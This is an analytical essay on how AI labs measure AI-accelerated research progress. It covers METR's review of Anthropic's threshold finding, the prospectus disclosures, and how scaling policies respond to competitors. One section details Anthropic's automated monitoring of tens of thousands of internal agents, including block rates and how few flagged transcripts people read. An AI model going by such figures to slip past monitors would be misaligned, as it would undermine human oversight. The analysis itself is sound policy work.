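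Google DeepMind found no speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the company's internal index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Google's index and Anthropic's combine different tests, so the two companies' progress may have been more similar than their results suggest.

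OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, gives a different kind of evidence. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which is their error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Models can reach the top score on a benchmark, but their loss can keep falling until they predict the text as well as possible. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

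The ratio is so large mainly because the earlier slope was so small. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, but through reinforcement learning, which does not show up in pretraining loss. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). At 14 points a year, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Jared Kaplan (2026) noted the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December.

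There is also an ordinary explanation for the bend. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then benefited all at once from two years of research and several larger training runs. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation to a lesser extent, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

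Capabilities indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models with downloadable weights, index scores at a fixed loss still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall. If that holds for the leading companies' models, loss misses about half of the improvement an index measures, and a sevenfold change in one is weak evidence of whether the other has doubled.

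### Assigning the cause to AI

A company that has measured a doubling still has to work out how much of it came from AI. One way is to trace the advances behind a new model and find out who made them. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, and concluded from interviews that people had made the important advances without much help from the models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to publish because the details would be useful to competitors.

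Anthropic also followed up on claims by its staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions of its own. Each contribution was real, but turned out to be smaller than the staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed less noticeable contributions that nobody reported.

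A company can also check its index by estimating how much AI should have sped up progress, given its effect on productivity, and comparing this with the change in the index. Earlier models, such as Opus 4.6, helped to build Mythos Preview, with a reported productivity gain of about 2×. Using exponents from 0.19 to 0.55, that gain would speed up progress by 1.1× to 1.5×. Even the lowest slope ratio was 1.86, so something else must have contributed, unless staff underestimated how much AI helped them or the bend was partly a measurement error.

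Timing can also help show whether AI caused an acceleration. A model can speed up only the work that comes after it, so the effect should appear some months after a company starts using a better model internally, and should grow as the models improve. A larger training run instead produces an immediate jump that later models do not repeat. Companies can also check how much their computing power and research staff grew over the same period, and subtract the progress that growth would normally have produced.

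In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI performs. A rising share would make AI a more plausible cause of a speedup but would not prove it, because the remaining work could still limit the overall pace.

The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment in which some of a company's research teams worked without AI for several months. METR struggled to find developers willing to do even half their tasks without AI, which suggests that few researchers would agree to this. A company racing its competitors would also be reluctant to ask them.

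## What happened when Anthropic reached its acceleration threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be very low. On November 10, it told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress. In the nine months between, Anthropic published two Risk Reports, METR reviewed the sections of both on automated research, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data.

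### The February Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its rewritten policy, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. It has five pages on automated research and 45 on sabotage. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete long software tasks to a high standard but was "far from being able to fully automate" research. The safeguards it listed were monitoring for research ability and checks for dangerous goals. Anthropic also hoped to develop new tests, because its models were becoming too capable for the current ones.

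Earlier that month, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that its models had reached the old entry-level threshold. It could sound more confident in the Risk Report partly because the new policy had dropped that threshold, and a model that might replace one junior researcher could still be far from replacing all of them.

In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was almost worthless as evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how badly people judge the help they get from AI. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that much of the other evidence was not public, including Anthropic's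 internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons not in the report. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any important field. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

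METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. Anthropic reached its threshold in this way six months later.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Through the summer, Anthropic continued to find that its models had not crossed the threshold. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and did not meet the test for dramatic acceleration.

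The August Risk Report reached the same conclusion about the threshold, although SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident in it than before. Anthropic also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which seemed more powerful than its top Mythos model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

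Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the unredacted version. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

Anthropic's public statement was therefore true, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. A gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the error in any estimate of this kind, so the private figures could not show that Anthropic was below the threshold. METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, a month before the report came out. Most researchers who worked on the question at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not.

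Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review of this report, because the company had not found that any model crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested a review but had not. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

### Eleven weeks of data

METR carried out its larger study from August 12 to October 29 and published it on November 5. Anthropic began arranging the study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR relies on donations and does not take payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

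METR's staff received much more than an outside tester normally would. thezvi quotes METR's list, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute, staff numbers, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much AI helped each team
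- forecasts of how a future model would score.

METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. Two of Anthropic's experts on measuring acceleration met with METR often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and to say whether its findings depended on that material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

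METR made two estimates of the speed-up. The first is the slope ratio of 1.9 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Its 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the statistical uncertainty in fitting a trend to one set of scores. The second is METR's overall judgement, after seeing all the evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. This range is wider because it also allows for the possibility that the index is misleading, but it still applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check.

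uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's text, includes METR's reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, if METR underrated causes other than AI, or if checkable tasks had improved faster than everything else. It could be too low if some growth rates had risen again recently, or if models' effects in the real world had grown faster than their scores.

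### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Other ordinary causes, such as new staff, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

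The published evidence for it is mostly timing and employees' statements. The trend became steeper around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. One researcher told METR that the company found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The Indian Express notes that employees' 12-fold estimate of their productivity gain was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

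Anthropic's own data show a similar change. In September, the company published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

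However, the index can't explain the start of the acceleration. Scores began to rise faster in October 2025, and four months later Claude was still leading less than 1% of the research. If AI was already responsible for the acceleration, it must have helped mainly by assisting people. That fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that assistance still accounted for most of the gain. It also fits METR's view that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since then.

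METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data, new ideas, or computers for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but it was not confident because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This matters because Anthropic's threshold requires a trend that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

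### Did progress double in the policy's sense?

Some critics doubted that the pace had doubled. Like dprkay, the philosopher Toby Ord allowed for a one-off jump at Mythos, and he estimated that the pace was only about 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

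An argument is hard to weigh when its main evidence is secret, but some things count in METR's favour. It repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a factor of about two. METR's staff had also not expected to find a large acceleration, because research gets harder over time and depends on compute. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after testing it with public data.

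Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than its own earlier ones. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up after a slow period. METR accepts that this is possible, but also suggests that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

Even if METR is right that the pace doubled, Anthropic may not have met its threshold by October. METR compared the current pace with the pace before October 2025. Anthropic's policy also requires the pace to be double what the company would expect now without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Other causes then added 0.2, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. The policy would require twice that, or 2.4, so a pace of 2 falls short.

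More generally, let *s* be AI's share of the speed-up, with the old pace set at 1. The pace needed to meet this part of the test is:

required pace = 2*s* / (2*s* − 1)

If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, progress has to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to reach the threshold. At 90%, it has to be 2.25 times as fast, and at 100%, twice as fast. If AI caused half or less of the speed-up, no pace is fast enough, because other causes would raise the baseline at least as much as AI raised the total.

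This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing significant before October 2025. If AI was already helping before then, the baseline is lower and the threshold is closer. The calculation also treats METR's 80% as a share of the added pace, but METR hasn't published its reasoning and may define the figure differently. Still, the calculation helps to explain why informed people disagreed. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. She would be right if AI's share was larger, if the pace was towards the upper end of METR's range, or if one counts what was likely to happen next. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected to happen next.

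### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its stock market listing, the document that tells investors about a company's business and risks. Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

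METR published its assessment three days later. On November 10, in the third version, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said this was not based on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

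Anthropic did not identify the future models, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It said that it was still assessing the data and their implications, and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus was an odd place to announce a safety finding, but companies have to warn investors about important risks, and Anthropic planned to list its shares later that month.

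In one respect, the decision went as Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the policy, because it didn't wait for proof of the doubling from current models. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, and if it had waited, it might have finished the next models before deciding. According to METR, three models more capable than any public one already existed. Model 2 had finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

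Companies usually have a commercial reason to deny that they have reached a danger threshold, which makes an admission more believable. Anthropic's reason to deny this finding was weaker, because investors may want to hear that a company's technology is improving twice as fast.

### Why Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold

The day before the third prospectus, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements in the two documents could both be true, although they look contradictory.

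Anthropic can apply the substitution test to a single model by asking whether it could replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost. It found that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so. The acceleration test concerns the pace of progress across several generations of models, including ones that do not exist yet. Mythos 5.2, released in November, could not have sped up the work that produced it, but research done with its help could lead to much better models in 2027. Anthropic could therefore expect the pace to double without finding a doubling in Mythos 5.2 itself.

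In July, Anthropic was already applying the acceleration test to individual models, and it found that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. This is a strange way to use a measure of pace, because a company could correctly clear every model while their small contributions together push the acceleration past a factor of two. Anthropic avoided that result in November by also assessing its overall trend.

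But the difference between a model and a trend matters under the policy, because some of Anthropic's strictest promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those it concludes cross the threshold for automated AI research. The company had now determined that it had met the threshold, but had said that its best released model had not. So it is not obvious whether any existing model counts as highly capable.

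### What Anthropic had to do next

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down when it meets the threshold. It lists measures that the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. One is to complete ambitious security research projects to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched these projects and set more detailed goals for them. The policy gives no date for finishing them.

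Another measure is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. This was becoming necessary, Anthropic warned investors, because the company might "lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude did more of the work, until no person or group could easily understand and control them.

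Anthropic had built part of this system by August. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, before an agent could carry it out. It assessed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second monitor examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. People read about 50 of those.

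That may be the only practical way to supervise so many agents, but it means AI does nearly all the monitoring. If people read one flagged transcript in 2,000, they depend on the automatic review to choose the right one. The figures also cover only agents on one platform, while Anthropic's plan extends to the company's human employees and its training data.

Two further measures are for Anthropic to test Claude systematically for bad tendencies, partly by studying its internal workings, and for Anthropic to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in the company's established bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic must describe its progress in its Risk Reports, which at this threshold are subject to review by at least one independent expert party.

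This last requirement may not always apply. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its list of planned measures only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy. The detailed section on external review requires it when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and contains redactions so important that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. If Anthropic decided that no current model was highly capable, it could argue that it need not commission a review. That argument would be awkward now that METR has reviewed two of its reports, and the Trust can demand a review anyway.

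When the rule applies, the reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. The company can withhold material from the reviewer only for legal reasons, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The next regular Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one.

Anthropic also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry at this threshold. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not either. The models should also be unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

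### What the 2025 policy would have required

Under the 2025 policy of Anthropic, the same speed-up would have had much larger consequences.

| | 2025 policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of a doubling | About 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year | Twice the pace expected without AI, and twice the fastest pace observed without it |
| If Anthropic is unsure | It treats the model as having crossed the threshold | The threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is |
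| Security | At least ASL-4, to prevent theft by states | Research projects on security, with protection against states as a recommendation to the industry |
| Misaligned models | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the main risks | Systematic testing, with results in Risk Reports |
| If safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, or no training of models at least as capable | Promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |

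The pace in 2026 would have been close to the old threshold of 1,000-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and may have passed it. This estimate assumes that scores on the index rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and that effective compute grew 35-fold a year before October 2025, as Anthropic had estimated for earlier years. A pace 1.9 times as fast then means growth of 35^1.9, or about 860-fold a year, just under the threshold. With METR's figure of 1.97 from the August data, growth is about 1,100-fold, just over it.

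Anthropic would not have needed to settle this, because it calls its own assessment of Mythos 5.2 "uncertain" and so has not shown that the model is well below the threshold. It would probably have had to act by August, when its private figures were very close to a doubling.

Under the old policy, Anthropic might well have had to stop training, because it thought a single company could hardly meet the security requirement. Or it might have found reasons to conclude that it had not reached the threshold, since a forecast about future models would have been easy to doubt. The weaker policy probably made the November determination more likely, but the determination also required much less of the company.

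### Checking a forecast that nobody can see

Most people cannot check whether Anthropic was right, because the company redacted evidence on every part of the acceleration test. The redactions include its forecasts for future models, the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

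Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day METR's assessment came out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he helps decide whether the company has met its thresholds.

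His reason is a good one for withholding methods but less convincing for withholding forecasts. If METR had found that one technique produced most of the gain, or that a feared shortage of data was not a problem, competitors could have saved months of work. A predicted score for an unnamed model would tell them how fast Anthropic expected to move but very little about how to do the same. Competitors might still speed up if they knew they were falling behind, but Anthropic had already said publicly that it expected a doubling. Because the commercial and safety reasons favour the same redactions, outsiders can't tell which reason led to any particular one.

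METR, an independent group with no financial interest in Anthropic, saw the forecasts, and its public conclusions were more alarming than those in Anthropic's August report. But METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Much of it had several plausible readings, so other experts with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. thezvi thought that the US Congress should obtain the full report and supported a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

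McCandlish also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where it stands relative to the policy and new steps on safety and security. The pretraining loss curve that Jared Kaplan published in December gives outsiders one more trend to follow, but the forecasts would be a more direct test. The forecasts should be much less useful to competitors once the models they cover are public, so Anthropic could release them then and let anyone compare the predicted scores with the real ones.

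## How do the policies respond to competitors' speed?

Anthropic's November determination was about the speed of its own research, but whether the company must now delay anything depends largely on its competitors. Several scaling policies have similar clauses, under which a rival's conduct changes what a company must do even when the danger from its own models hasn't changed. Most of these clauses let a company relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, though a few require it to do more if its rivals are careful.

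### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example of such an emergency, "a clearly bad actor" whose reckless scaling would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have met these conditions.

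Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024 and moved it to a footnote. Under the 2025 wording, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the existing danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

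The justification also changed. In 2023, Anthropic would have had to argue that its AI could help prevent a catastrophe, but from 2024 it only had to argue that its own models would make a bad situation no more than slightly worse.

OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, with more conditions. If another developer produces a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

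OpenAI has to wait until a rival's model exists before lowering its safeguards, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. OpenAI also has a minimum standard, which Anthropic's footnote lacked, but that minimum depends on the rival. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI normally requires a 9, and a careless competitor has a 3. OpenAI could go down to a 4 if it thought that overall risk would barely rise. If every other company had the same rule, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than the careless competitor's.

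Google DeepMind took a similar position in 2025. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what other organisations did.

Meta's 2025 framework has no separate exception, but competitors can affect how it classifies a model. A model reaches Meta's "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out this argument by excluding other companies' language models from the background risk. xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions is a fixed number, so it doesn't depend on what competitors do.

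### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 rather than invoking its exception. At the time, by its own account, careful developers were not yet losing out to careless ones in the way it feared.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy drops the promise to hold back any model capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It also drops the detailed rules for pausing training and withdrawing models. Another requirement it removes is that, once AI could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had expected to require security against theft by states of itself at higher levels, but Version 3.0 makes this a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections already in place.

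Anthropic now lists two sets of measures for each danger. It plans to take the first set regardless of what its competitors do, and it thinks the second set would keep risk low if the whole industry adopted it.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
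| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for better-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
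| Automated AI research | Run security research projects, log all critical development work and test Claude systematically | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, the developer's own staff and the AI itself |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between the two columns is widest for automated research.

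The recommended level of security also depends on who else follows the recommendations. Developers under credible common rules would not have to treat one another as potential thieves, so each could plan for fewer attackers. An agreement could therefore make the higher standard easier to meet.

Williams and Freund describe the rewrite as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower that level if competitors did not match it. Now Anthropic starts from a lower level and promises to raise it only if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

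Anthropic added requirements for explaining a decision to go ahead when it finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry. If it goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also cover how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Normally, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

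Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. The promise should make it harder to hide a large total risk behind a small difference between companies, but it does not stop Anthropic from going ahead.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy covers three situations that involve competitors. Anthropic promises to delay in two of them, and both concern only "highly capable" models.

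| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently develop one, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
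| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence that the competitor has put it in place | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first rule requires a delay only for as long as the lead lasts. Suppose Anthropic needs five more months to finish its safeguards, and its nearest rival is three months behind. Anthropic would have to wait up to three months, and could then continue with two months of safety work still to do. It might be able to continue earlier, because the promise ends once the lead is no longer "significant", and the policy does not specify how long a significant lead is.

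The second rule applies only if every relevant competitor has adequate safeguards. Suppose there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of having them. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If Anthropic had only a 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each competitor with adequate safeguards, the chance that the rule applied would fall to (0.8 × 0.7)⁴, or about 10%.

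Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it may also pause in other cases, but it was always free to do that.

The new rules also reverse the effect of uncertainty. Under the 2025 policy, doubt about a model was a reason to stop. The appendix requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so doubt about them favours continuing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack such evidence.

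The first rule also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply even if no current model is highly capable. The November determination rested on expected models, so it may have made the rule relevant. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that it was well ahead, and METR studied only Anthropic's own pace.

### The argument from marginal risk

The case for these changes rests on marginal risk, the risk a company adds beyond what others already pose:

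marginal risk = total risk if the company continues − total risk if it stops

The public's safety depends on the total risk. If the most careful developer stops until its safeguards are ready while the others continue, dangerous models still arrive, but from companies with weaker protections. Customers and researchers move to those companies, and the careful developer can no longer study the most advanced systems or show that strong safeguards are practical. The pause could therefore raise the total risk, in which case the careful developer's marginal risk would be negative.

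Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the new policy in February 2026 by arguing that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, and could use it to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a leading company has more influence when it proposes that everyone slow down, because it is offering to give something up. He does not regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back, because he thinks some competitors simply want to win.

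The pause could also be very long. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's models might reach the old thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to protect them from state attackers by then unless Anthropic stopped development, perhaps for years, or restricted it so much that the effect was similar. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not think anyone can describe those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

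### Would a pause leave the total risk unchanged?

The policies' response depends on the danger. Suppose two companies offer models that would each give a terrorist group a 10% chance of building a weapon. If the models offer the same help, a group that fails with one will gain little from the other. The total risk is therefore close to 10% whether one or both models are available, and a company that withdraws its own model barely reduces it.

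Suppose that two companies each have a 10% chance of losing control of their own AI, independently of each other. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If one company stops and the other's risk stays the same, the chance falls to 10%. For the pause to increase the overall risk, the remaining company's risk would have to rise from 10% to more than 19%. That is possible if the company takes over its rival's customers and staff and becomes more reckless, but this is a much stronger claim than saying the company will carry on as before.

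The marginal risk argument therefore works better for misuse than for loss of control. It is also weak for a company at the frontier, because if its next model can do something no other model can, all the added risk comes from that company. Anthropic's rule about having a lead reflects this, but only for automated research.

Karnofsky's argument is much stronger against a pause of several years than against a short one. A company that stops for two months can still sell its existing models and do safety research on them, and if it was three months ahead, it will still be ahead when it resumes. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in 2026 and remained a competitor.

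Williams and Freund think a pause might also prompt governments or other companies to act, because it would be a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt a Risk Report would have the same effect if it found the risk unacceptable but justified deployment anyway. Karnofsky expects people to dismiss a pause as a false alarm. No leading company has tested either prediction with a long pause.

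### Can a company judge its rivals?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used Anthropic's private data but did not settle whether the company's models had crossed the threshold. A competitor would have to make a similar judgement from released models, published reports and rumour.

Karnofsky agrees that companies know little about one another's safeguards, or about models that rivals are still training or using only internally. He considers this a reason not to make firm promises about matching competitors. But this ignorance also weakens the case for going ahead, because if Anthropic can't tell how dangerous its competitors' models are, it can't be confident that its own models add little risk.

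Anthropic also has a motive to think badly of competitors, because careless rivals give it a reason to continue. Williams and Freund warned that a company relying on the old exception would be tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. That temptation remains under the new policy, but Anthropic must now put its comparison with competitors in writing, and the board and the Trust must approve it in the most important cases.

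### Does a company's own progress speed up its rivals?

If it does, a company that continues is responsible both for the risk from its own models and for making its competitors' models arrive sooner. The simple comparison of safeguards leaves out the second effect.

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment partly to avoid helping others go faster. Secrecy can limit imitation, but when one company releases a much better model, its rivals still have reason to spend more and release their own models sooner.

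Karnofsky's argument assumes that competitors respond to what Anthropic does, since he expects a pause to encourage them. They might also respond to its advances. If they are already going as fast as they can, neither Anthropic's progress nor a pause would speed them up.

In October 2026, the policy campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for a list of actions, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitments, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Only one company can be first, so if two careful companies both believe that comment, each has a reason to go faster than the other, even without a careless rival.

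Amodei replied by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic, such as strict filters on biological questions, the delay of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that the losses were substantial. These decisions show that Anthropic is willing to accept some losses that its competitors may avoid, so some restraint is possible despite competition. A halt to development would have led to much larger losses.

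### Two companies that wait for each other

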